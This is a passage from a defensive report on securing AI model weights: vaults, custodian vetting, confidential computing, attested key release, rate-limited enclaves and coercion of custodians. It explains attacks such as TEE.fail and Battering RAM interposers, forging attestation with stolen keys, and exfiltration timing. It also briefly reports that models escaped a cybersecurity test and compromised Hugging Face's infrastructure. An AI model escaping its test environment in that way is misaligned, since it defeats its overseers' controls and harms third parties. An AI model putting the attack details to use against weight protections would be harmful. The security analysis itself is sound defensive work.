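Only one ten-billionth of the signal's power gets out. Ordinary data centres have no comparable protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend adequate controls on such signals outside classified settings.

The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones. The ban targets conferencing equipment, but read literally it would also rule out a palm-vein reader beside the vault, because the reader contains a camera.

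Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much of ICD 705 an AI developer needs, which depends on whether the developer fears only theft or also sabotage. They also don't know how much a certificate would be worth, since the developer's own security chief would approve the room and would have more reason than a government accreditor to overlook a fault that is expensive to fix.

### Two people at all times

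The draft has five levels of staff vetting, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort who stays with them throughout and logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, which presumably means whenever anyone is inside, because the draft also has rules for unoccupied rooms.

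Requiring two people to be present is stricter than requiring two credentials. The Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access*, part of a general catalogue of security measures, calls for two authorised people with separate cards, keys or PINs. A lock can check only the credentials, and one thief could steal both, so the vestibule also has to count people.

Under the rule, keeping two custodians in a room around the clock takes 2 × 168 = 336 staff hours a week, or about ten people working 35 hours each. That is twice as many people as in a 3-of-5 quorum, and each additional custodian is another person an attacker could recruit.

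If two of the ten are working for an attacker, fixed partnerships carry a 1 in 9 chance that they always work together. With a random partner for each shift, they work together on one shift in nine on average, or about 28 times in a year of 250 shifts. Rotation therefore limits their time together but makes it almost certain that they get some. Requiring a third custodian to release the key from the vault would stop them from taking it, but not from tampering with the servers, so somebody outside the room should review what each pair did.

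### How fast the guards must come

The draft's alarm response times come from ICD 705. Guards must respond within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, and within 15 if staff lock it in a government-approved container when they leave. Servers with weights in memory resemble accessible material, and an HSM in a safe resembles material locked in a container.

A safe has to hold out until the guards arrive:

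required resistance = response time − time from the alarm until the intruder reaches the safe

In this invented example, forcing both vestibule doors takes two minutes and crossing the room takes 30 seconds. An intruder reaches the safe two and a half minutes after the alarm if a sensor on the outer door triggers it immediately, but only 30 seconds after the alarm if that sensor fails and the motion detector in the room triggers it instead.

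| Alarm comes from | Resistance needed, 5-minute response | Resistance needed, 15-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| Outer door | 2.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Motion detector in the room | 4.5 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

The draft doesn't specify how long a safe must resist. The US government rates its Class 5 security containers for ten minutes of forced entry. A safe that lasted exactly that long would be enough if the response took five minutes. If the response took 15 minutes and the alarm was at the outer door, the intruder would have the safe open after 12.5 minutes and have 2.5 minutes left to carry off the HSM. The rating is in man-minutes, so two people working together might open the safe faster.

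A thief who escapes with an intact HSM can work on it for months, so a vault's owner should plan for the five-minute response even when the HSM is in a safe. Moving the sensors outwards also helps and probably costs less than a better safe. A wall that takes an hour to cut through adds no useful delay if the alarm sounds only once the intruder is inside.

The guards who respond also have to be able to stop the robbers. At the Chicago data facility in RAND's study, the robbers incapacitated the guard on site.

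### What developers are known to do

There is little public evidence about physical security at AI companies. The best-known report, published by the *Financial Times* in July 2025, cited unnamed people close to OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes that report, OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for access to sensitive laboratories, disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, and blocked internet connections by default. It also used "tenting", which restricts each project to people with specific permission. One source complained that "you either had everything or nothing", though access had since become more flexible.

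The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI's data centres had stricter entry rules. The company described the changes as part of a broader investment rather than a response to a particular incident. SiliconANGLE reports that the effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Fingerprint readers can't prevent a rival from training on a model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

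The reported fingerprint scans control entry to rooms. Neither account describes a scan that releases a decryption key, so neither is evidence of a biometric vault for weights.

Other developers' claims are self-reported. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights. Most of the examples it gave were digital. Google has published more about its buildings, describing biometric checks, metal detectors and laser-based intrusion detection at its data centres. Those descriptions cover its computing business in general, so they don't show how it stores the weights of its best models.

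None of this meets SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers falls short, and developers will probably not reach SL5 on their present path before AI can automate AI research. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

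### Standards for AI data centres

In August 2026, RAND published 262 controls for SL3, intended to protect against organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and designed them so that a developer could introduce them gradually. The SL5 draft uses the same catalogue but covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom chips. It is meant to ensure that by 2028 or 2029, developers can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

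A developer can start without either document by using a separate RAND list of basic measures, which includes badges, guards, surveillance, and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices.

NIST is also writing guidance for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares them with scientific supercomputers and looks for gaps in their security. The initial public draft, SP 800-239, is dated 27 July 2026 and was open for comment until 25 September. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October.

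The draft is of limited use for designing a guarded room, because Guo and Tomlinson deal with the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. They do discuss insiders and compromised suppliers as threats, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The firm says the draft is voluntary for private companies but expects a final version to appear in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

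### Shared buildings and contractors

Many developers rent space or computing power in data centres that other companies operate. The operator's staff may hold keys to the room, and other tenants' technicians may walk past its door. Mondaq reports that the NIST draft treats security in shared data centres as a joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, with most of the emphasis on operators. Sharing responsibility makes it easy to neglect tasks such as checking visitors' badges, because each party can assume that another is doing them.

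A tenant can add its own security measures. Google says it may run its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors when it puts servers in other companies' data centres. A tenant with a single rack has less bargaining power to arrange this.

Power, cooling and fire suppression often serve the whole building, including the vault. An attacker who controls the cooling could overheat the vault's room until the HSM's temperature sensor erased the key. A false fire alarm might unlock the exits and bring in people nobody has had time to vet. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how to isolate these systems for a Red Zone, or whether the machines that hold the weights need their own rack, room or building.

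At least one of the people escorting a contractor should understand the work. An escort who doesn't can see that the technician has opened the right cabinet, but may not recognise that the replacement circuit board has an extra chip. Whoever schedules the visit should also call the contractor's office on a known number to confirm the technician's name, because a uniform and a work order are easy to fake.

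### Can a private company vet its own staff?

Under the SL5 draft, staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the applicant and their references. Full screening is repeated every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff must accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

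A private company can't screen its staff as thoroughly as a government can. It has no access to intelligence files, and it can fire someone for lying on its screening form, whereas lying on the government's form is a crime. US law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, though their accuracy is disputed. If a foreign intelligence service recruits a custodian the day after a screening, the next one may be 13 months away, and until then only day-to-day monitoring could reveal the recruitment.

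Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and they leave open whether it is enough for SL5. Developers might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. In their draft, the researchers don't yet say how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, which matters in an industry that recruits worldwide. They also question whether intensive monitoring is practical under California and Illinois privacy laws. The Institute for Progress has published a proposal for a national SL5 programme that would include personnel and facility security.

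Government vetting would give a developer better information about its custodians, but it has missed some very damaging spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time.

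## Protecting the weights after the vault opens

A model that serves users can't stay locked in the vault, because ordinary processors need its weights unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature for the scale and performance that AI inference (running a trained model to get answers) requires. So an unencrypted copy of the weights has to exist somewhere while the model is in use.

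### From storage to the accelerator

The encrypted file travels from storage over the data centre's network to a server. On an ordinary server, software on the main processor (the CPU) decrypts the file in the server's main memory and copies the weights over an internal link to the accelerators. Each accelerator stores its part of the model in its own memory and sends the weights from there to its computing cores. A B200 accelerator has 183 gigabytes of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*), so a one-terabyte model needs at least six.

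Confidential computing reduces the number of places where an intruder could read the weights:

| Place | Ordinary server | Server with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Main memory | Readable | Readable only inside a protected area, if at all |
| Link from CPU to accelerator | Readable | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Closed to the rest of the server |
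| Computing cores | Readable | Readable |
| Links between accelerators | Readable | Encrypted on some recent systems |

Published descriptions differ on whether data in accelerator memory is encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as unencrypted but private to the accelerator, while Asad and Grunseid write that it stays encrypted on the B200. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security without testing it, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer.

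No accelerator on sale encrypts the data inside its cores. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles unencrypted data, although heat from the chips makes a tamper-resistant enclosure hard to build.

### An archive and a service

Suppose a developer opens an archived model twice a year and loads it on one machine for four hours each time. The weights are then readable for eight machine-hours a year. A service with 100 servers, each holding a full copy and running all year, leaves them readable for 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 machine-hours a year, about 110,000 times as many.

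Fingerprint readers and quorums suit the archive because three custodians can meet twice a year. But if each of the 100 servers restarts once a month, the service needs 1,200 key releases a year, more than three a day, some in the middle of the night. Custodians who had to approve every release would probably stop reading the requests.

The owner can instead have the custodians approve a release policy that software applies. The policy lists which machines may receive the key, what software they must run, and when the permission expires. A quorum then meets only when the policy changes, for example after a software update. The biometric checks protect the policy, and the safety of each release depends on how reliably a machine's identity and software can be verified.

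### Trusted execution environments

Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE. The hardware keeps every other program, including the operating system, out of the TEE's memory, which is usually encrypted. It disables the debugging tools that would let someone pause the software and inspect it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the TEE is running.

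The protection has to extend to the accelerator, which is a separate device. In one design, only the accelerator has the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data it can't read. In another, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The first design is safer because the CPU's software never handles decrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation that includes the B200, still depend on a CPU TEE to isolate memory and verify code.

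A common objection to this encryption used to be that it slowed models down. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-accelerator server with the protection on and off. When the server was answering queries, protection reduced its output by about 1% to 3% if it was configured well and 30% to 40% if it was configured badly. Output fell by 10% to 13% during training, when the accelerators exchange far more data, all of it encrypted. Confidential.ai has an interest in low figures, but Asad and Grunseid write that NVIDIA has reported a similarly small overhead for inference.

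A bigger problem is the number of components that have to work. In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The isolation also prevents the developer's own security staff from looking inside a TEE they suspect is compromised.

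### Releasing the key to a machine

Attested key release is an identity check for computers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes it for a developer whose model will run on somebody else's machines:

1. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and stores the key together with a release policy.
2. The machine's operator starts that software in a TEE, and the hardware records a measurement of it, in effect a fingerprint of the code.
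3. A verifier, which is a separate program, sends the TEE a single-use nonce.
4. Software in the TEE collects signed evidence about the CPU, the accelerator and the measured code, all tied to the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected software or firmware, and disabled security features.
6. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key into the TEE over a secure channel.
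7. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

Changing a single line of the software changes its measurement, so a thief can't add a command that copies out the weights and still receive the key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must "fail closed", meaning it withholds the key whenever anything doesn't match. It must also log each release of the key without recording the key itself or the weights.

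A developer may want to impose such conditions on a customer as well as on its own staff. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation post by Imran Siddique of the confidential computing company OPAQUE, gives the example of a business that wants to run a model on its own machines because its records are sensitive. The developer wants to let only an approved program use the weights. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from September 2026, lets the developer attach release conditions to the encrypted model.

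Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains how the check works. The customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The hardware then produces evidence that ties the challenge to the measured software and to a transport key specific to that launch. The broker checks the evidence's certificates, signatures, revocation status, and freshness. It then encrypts the decryption key so that only that launch can open it, which makes a recording of the exchange useless to an eavesdropper. The developer can later withdraw permission, which stops further key releases but can't bring back a copy that somebody has already extracted.

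There is little independent evidence so far that the standard works on real hardware. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by two cloud companies. Outsiders can run 91 public tests, but these check the protocol's logic with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the accelerator. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program, with a placeholder for the key. Passing all 91 tests shows that the code follows its specification, but a developer still has to test the actual server before trusting it with a model.

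Attestation also can't show that the approved software is safe. If a flaw in the program lets a remote intruder read its memory, the evidence will still be correct and the broker will still release the key. Thiergart and colleagues raise a subtler version of this problem, in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to send data out. They know of no current accelerator that prevents it. One remedy they consider promising is to restrict the machine to a few fixed operations that the developer has checked both separately and in combination.

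### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that defeat TEEs on Intel and AMD server processors. Both require physical access to a server. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail records the encrypted data travelling to and from memory and works out secrets from it. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker reach protected data.

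Both attacks work because the processor produces the same encrypted result each time it writes the same data to the same address, which leaves patterns in the data visible. An older Intel design for personal computers changed the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Fixing current processors would require changing their encryption hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

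The researchers report that the equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000 and a Battering RAM interposer about $50. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind.

An attacker who uses either method on the server that runs a model could read data that the TEE was supposed to hide, though the guards and the two-person rule make that difficult in a well-run data centre. Theft of the processor's attestation key, which Intel's TEEs keep in main memory, is a more serious danger. A thief can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to forge evidence that the server is running approved software in an intact TEE. A key broker that accepts any genuine processor would then release the key to the weights. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key that made it was stolen.

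Sakurai proposes checking who manages the machine as well as what it is. Each processor has a unique identifier, which the manufacturer's certificates also cover. Under TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor on its premises, and the verifier accepts evidence only from processors with such a certificate. The verifier therefore rejects evidence forged on the thief's own server, because the stolen key belongs to a processor without one. In tests of a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies. A developer that owns its servers could achieve much the same by listing their processors' identifiers in the release policy.

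TEE Anchor doesn't protect against an attacker who reaches the organisation's own machines through careless management or a compromised supplier. Sakurai leaves it to the organisation to prevent both. A technician left alone at a server for a few minutes with an interposer is still a threat, so confidential computing doesn't replace guards and escorts.

RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, include TEEs with protection against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial accelerators exclude such attacks from their threat models. So a developer can't reach either level just by buying accelerators with confidential computing.

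### Computing inside a sealed module

A secure weight module would allow a model to be used without revealing its weights, much as an HSM does with a key. Once the encrypted weights were loaded, the module would only take in questions and send out answers. Gekker and colleagues describe such a module as a tamper-resistant box that stores the weights and does all the computation inside. It would have no operating system or general-purpose software, and its hardware would accept only a few kinds of request.

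The proposed module differs from a TEE mostly in size and purpose. A TEE protects part of a general-purpose machine that can run almost any program, so a single flaw in the surrounding software may let an attacker in. The module's chip would have a memory that accepts the weights once, a separate area for questions and answers, and fixed connections between the two that can't carry weights out. A second circuit would monitor for any operation outside the permitted set. Because the chip would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its design never outputs the weights, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

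Nobody has built this module. It needs something as powerful as a full accelerator inside a tamper-resistant case, whereas an HSM needs only a simple chip. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. They suggest it should lose less than 10% of performance compared with unprotected hardware.

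The module would also protect the weights in only some of their uses. Training changes the weights constantly, and researchers who study how a model works need to read them directly. A module that only lets users put questions to the model allows neither, so the developer would still need a guarded place for the original weights.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

A developer that can't put the model in a sealed box can try to seal the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built facility for running trained models at SL5. The design strictly divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send data backwards. RAND also calls for formal methods,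 or mathematical proofs, to show that the most critical components and the rules for exchanges between parts meet their specifications.

The facility needs an outbound path for the model's answers. A data diode on that path stops an intruder from sending commands back through it, but doesn't stop stolen weights from leaving, so another control has to limit what goes out.

RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access among the design's operating constraints, and recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its product weekly and serves customers over the internet would find it hard to work under these constraints.

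RAND writes that such centres can be built today with proven technology. That is a large change from 2024, when it judged SL5 out of reach, but the claim covers only running finished models under those constraints. RAND also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim rests on an analysis of the components rather than a working building.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

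Once the weights are unencrypted in memory, their size becomes a useful defence again. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting every system with direct access to protected weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside one building, and limiting how fast data can leave it. Hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it. The time needed to steal a file is at least:

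time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The last column uses RAND's planning figure of a tenth of the full size.

| Outbound limit | One terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
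| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 2.5 years |

These are minimum times for a thief who uses the connection's full capacity and no other route. A thief who hides the weights inside ordinary-looking answers gets only a fraction of that rate. At 100 kilobits per second, the security team has at least three months to notice even the smaller theft.

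A research laboratory can work within such a limit because text needs little bandwidth. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second for each user, and a token is about four bytes. Each user then needs 50 × 4 × 8 = 1,600 bits per second, so a limit of 100 kilobits per second allows about 60 people to receive answers at once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

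A popular public service sends out too much data for an outbound rate limit to protect the weights. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in 83 minutes. Splitting the service across 1,000 separately limited servers would lower the rate for each to 1.6 megabits per second, so a thief who controlled one server would need 58 days. But a thief who controlled all of them could take a different thousandth of the file from each and still finish in 83 minutes.

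Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. In their draft, they focus mainly on a developer that uses its best model internally for AI research, and they ban all connections between the protected network and the outside world.

The limit does nothing for the 32-byte key, which has to stay in hardware that the servers' ordinary software can't read.

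### What no door lock stops

A remote intruder can bypass the vault and target the decrypted weights on the running servers. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can keep the intruder out of the servers' memory if the flaw is in the operating system or the cloud company's software, but not if it is in the approved program. In that case, the limit on outbound data may be the only thing that slows the theft.

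Thieves can also steal software credentials, such as an engineer's password or the access token that one program uses to log in to another. Under a simple system, a thief with the right login can start a new server and have it request the key like any other server. Attested release makes that login much less useful, because the server must also run approved software. But if the same login can approve new software, the thief can sign a program that copies the weights, and the broker will accept it. The authority to sign software therefore needs the same protection as the vault, including a quorum. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention insecure backups, which a thief with a stolen login could download. Thiergart expected developers to move weights off researchers' laptops and keep them only in data centres.

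AI systems may make remote intrusion easier. OPAQUE (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that, during a cybersecurity test with some safeguards reduced, its models escaped the test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RAND grades attackers partly by how many people they employ, so its grades may understate what a small group can now do.

A rival can also imitate the model through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. A billion tokens of answers, at four bytes each, take up four gigabytes, or 0.4% of the terabyte file. Sending them would take under nine hours even at a limit of one megabit per second, and they would look like ordinary traffic because the service sells answers. The rival has to pay for the queries and the training, and the imitation may be worse than the original.

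Gekker and colleagues consider this an open problem even for a secure weight module. They suggest giving users only the few most likely next tokens instead of the probability of every possible one, hiding the model's reasoning, adding a little random noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Hiding the reasoning and adding noise make the service worse for honest customers too. Monitoring questions affects them less, but a rival can spread its questions over many accounts.

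## When a custodian is forced to open the vault

A custodian acting under threat still passes every identity check. The pressure can come from violence, threats to the custodian's family, blackmail or a court order, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

Violence is quick but hard to hide, because the attacker has to stay close to the victim. An attacker who holds the custodian's family hostage can send the custodian into the building alone, past guards who recognize the custodian. Blackmail may last for months, and the victim may fear exposure more than the theft. A court order is official and may be public, and a custodian who resists it may go to prison.

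### What happens to cryptocurrency holders

The best evidence on coercion comes from cryptocurrency, because many owners keep the keys to large holdings at home. Olejnik, in *Physical attacks on crypto holders*, explains that anyone who gets the key or recovery phrase can move the money quickly without going through a bank. Physical attacks to get these secrets are known as wrench attacks, after a web comic in which a character suggests beating a password out of someone with a $5 wrench instead of breaking the encryption.

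*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study, analysed 105 attacks that the press reported between 2014 and October 2023. The attackers got the money or the means of access in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six was unclear. In three cases, robbers broke into cryptocurrency companies and assaulted the staff, which is the closest parallel to a raid on a vault. The researchers found no link between a victim's security experience and the risk of attack.

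The researchers also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. Victims had reported only two to the police. Blackmail and verbal abuse accounted for six incidents in the interviews but only three in the much larger set of news reports, so press counts probably understate blackmail more than any other kind of attack.

Later counts show a rise but differ on its size. Jameson Lopp, a security specialist who has kept a public list of attacks since 2014, logged about 70 in 2025, his highest annual count, according to The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026). CertiK (2026), which sells security services to cryptocurrency firms, counted 72. Its half-year report, *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks*, lists another 52 by the end of June 2026, 33 of them in France.

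French official figures are much higher. Prosecutors recorded 18 kidnappings and attempted kidnappings in 2024, 67 in 2025 and 47 by late April 2026 (Doğansoy, 2026, *France : les « crypto-enlèvements » explosent, 135 faits recensés depuis 2023*). The interior ministry counted 90 cases by mid-August (Comben, 2026, *France Is World's Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners*), but its figure also includes threats and violent theft.

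| Who counted | Where | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jameson Lopp | World | About 70 | No separate figure |
| CertiK | World | 72 | 52 by end of June |
| CertiK | France | 10 by end of June | 33 by end of June |
| French prosecutors | France | 67 | 47 by late April |
| French interior ministry | France | Not recorded | 90 by mid-August |

Prosecutors found nearly as many cases in France in 2025 as Lopp and CertiK each found in the whole world. France's interior minister reported 77 cases for the first half of 2026, more than twice CertiK's 33. Public lists therefore miss many cases, even in a country where the press follows these crimes closely. The ministry's series began on 1 January 2026, so it is still too short to show a trend.

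The share of attacks that end in payment may be falling. Xakep's *Семейной паре два часа угрожали оружием с целью украсть криптовалюту* (2026) cites a finding by the analysis company Chainalysis that 12 of 46 attempts worldwide ended in payment in the first half of 2026. That is 26%, compared with 49% in 2025 and 67% in 2024. Some victims may have paid without reporting it, and a failed attack can still injure somebody.

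### David Balland's kidnapping

In January 2025, kidnappers seized David Balland and his partner. Balland co-founded Ledger, a French company that makes hardware wallets, small devices that keep cryptocurrency keys off internet-connected computers. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and sent it to his associates with a ransom demand, according to Unchained's *Physical Attacks Are on the Rise*. Cyber Security News puts the demand at €10 million. Police freed both victims.

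The kidnappers used the severed finger to frighten people they could not reach, not to pass a fingerprint reader as in the Malaysian car theft. A liveness check would therefore have made no difference. Any vault that relies on a distant colleague to refuse a request has to account for this kind of pressure.

French prosecutors date the country's wave of attacks from Balland's kidnapping, according to Cryptoast's *Crypto-rapt* (2026). Organisers often hire others to carry out the violence. Police suspect three men of directing kidnappings over social media from their prison cells, according to Loupia's *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (2026).

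Attackers often target families. Comben reports that relatives and acquaintances made up 25% to 30% of victims worldwide by early 2026, and more than 40% in France. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reports that five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans for 40 minutes in January 2026 to get an access code.

### From wallets to weights

Thieves can often force a victim to hand over cryptocurrency at home, but to steal model weights they have to get the custodian to a guarded site and past the people there, then get the key or the decrypted file out.

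Bank robberies show how criminals can force a custodian to open a vault. In December 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland coerced two Northern Bank officials at once by holding their families hostage overnight. The two men went to work the next day as instructed, and after closing time they helped the robbers take £26.5 million from the bank's cash centre in Belfast. In 2006, robbers in Kent kidnapped the manager of a Securitas cash depot, his wife and his young son, and took £53 million. Guards and procedures did not prevent either robbery.

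Anyone can spend stolen bitcoin, but a stolen model is worth much less to a gang without a customer or the computers to run it. That should make attacks on custodians rarer, but the attackers are more likely to have a state or a rich company behind them and to be more patient than the teenagers hired in some French cases.

Stolen weights are harder to recover than stolen cryptocurrency, because no authority can freeze a copied file. Cryptocurrency transfers are generally irreversible, but the authorities can sometimes freeze the money. After a kidnapping in Malaysia in April 2026, they recovered 2.46 million of the 3 million USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) that the family had paid, according to CertiK.

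There is no comparable set of cases involving AI staff. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a man previously linked to an anti-AI activist group allegedly expressed interest in harming them. The reported threat did not involve stealing a model, but it does show that strangers can identify AI companies' employees and offices, which a coercer would also have to do.

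In France, leaked data may have made victims easier to find. Comben reports that Chainalysis suspects a tax official helped set off the wave of attacks by leaking the details of cryptocurrency owners, though Lider's *Kripto napadi u Francuskoj* points out that nobody has proved a causal link. A vault's owner should keep the list of custodians secret. Payroll records, travel bookings and a job title on a networking site can all reveal who is on it.

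### Duress fingers and codes

A duress signal lets a custodian call for help while appearing to obey. The custodian might enrol the right index finger for normal use and the left ring finger for emergencies, or signal an emergency by adding one to the last digit of a PIN. The reader shows the same message either way, but the emergency finger or PIN silently alerts a security team.

Accidental alarms should be rare. If three custodians open a vault together once a week, they go through 156 checks a year. If a custodian uses the wrong finger once in 1,000 checks, the security team gets a false alarm about every six years.

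An attacker who has watched the custodian for weeks may know which finger the custodian normally uses and insist on it. Custodians can make this harder by enrolling several fingers for normal use and alternating between them. If the reader prompts for random fingers, as some liveness checks do, the custodian needs a different duress signal, such as presenting the requested fingers in reverse order.

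The owner also has to decide what the vault does next. It could open normally while guards prepare to stop the thief at the exit, which keeps the custodian safest at the reader but puts the weights at risk. It could report a fault, though the attacker may blame the custodian. Or it could release a decoy, such as the key to an older and weaker model. The attacker may not discover the swap until they run the model. The custodian could be safe by then, unless the attacker keeps a hostage until the test is finished.

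If armed men are holding the custodian's children in another town, the custodian may decide not to use the signal, because an alarm that sends police to the vault might get the children killed. The alert should therefore go first to people who can locate the family and quietly plan a rescue. CertiK advises families to agree on code words and check-in routines. A security officer could call each custodian's home before an opening and listen for the code word.

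*Boomerang* (2026), a proposal for storing bitcoin, builds a duress check into every withdrawal. Five people have to approve the withdrawal, and each selects a set of countries on their device. A wrong selection sends an encrypted alert to rescuers, but the withdrawal appears to proceed as usual. Even an attacker who understands exactly how the system works may not know which selection is right.

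### Sensing fear

A custodian may be too frightened to send a duress signal, so some researchers have tried to detect fear automatically. In *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance*, Payas Gupta and Debin Gao (2010) generated a cryptographic key from a person's voice and the electrical conductance of their skin. Stress makes the sweat glands more active, and moist skin conducts electricity better, so a frightened person would produce the wrong key even if they said the right words.

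Gupta and Gao tested the idea on 39 people and called both error rates moderate. Researchers can't ethically frighten volunteers as much as an armed gang would, so the results can't show how well the method detects real coercion.

Even a much better sensor would have a problem, because coercion is so rare. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of coerced custodians and wrongly flags 5% of calm ones, and that one check in 10,000 involves coercion:

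share of alarms that are real = (0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.18%

About 555 of every 556 alarms would be false. With 156 checks a year, the vault would produce nearly eight false alarms, and guards would soon expect each new alarm to be false. About one opening in seven would set off at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Illness, an argument at home or a run up the stairs can also change skin conductance. The sensor could miss real coercion, because a blackmailed custodian may have had months to get used to the situation and an attacker could sedate a victim. If the sensor blocks the key outright, a frightened victim can't comply even to save their own life. A sensor that only prompts a private conversation with a colleague would do less harm when it is wrong.

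### A secret the custodian doesn't know

An attacker can't force people to reveal a password they aren't aware of knowing. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Hristo Bojinov, Daniel Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) describes a system based on this idea. The system uses implicit learning, in which people get better at a pattern through practice without being able to describe it, as with riding a bicycle.

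The system trains users with a computer game. Objects fall down six columns, and the player presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. Most of the objects follow a hidden sequence of 30 keystrokes that repeats about a hundred times, with random stretches in between to disguise it. Training takes 30 to 60 minutes. To log in, the user plays the game again with a mixture of the trained sequence and unfamiliar ones. The system accepts a user who performs measurably better on the trained sequence.

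In each sequence, every ordered pair of different keys occurs exactly once. The number of possible sequences is:

6⁴ × 24⁶ ≈ 248 billion ≈ 2³⁸

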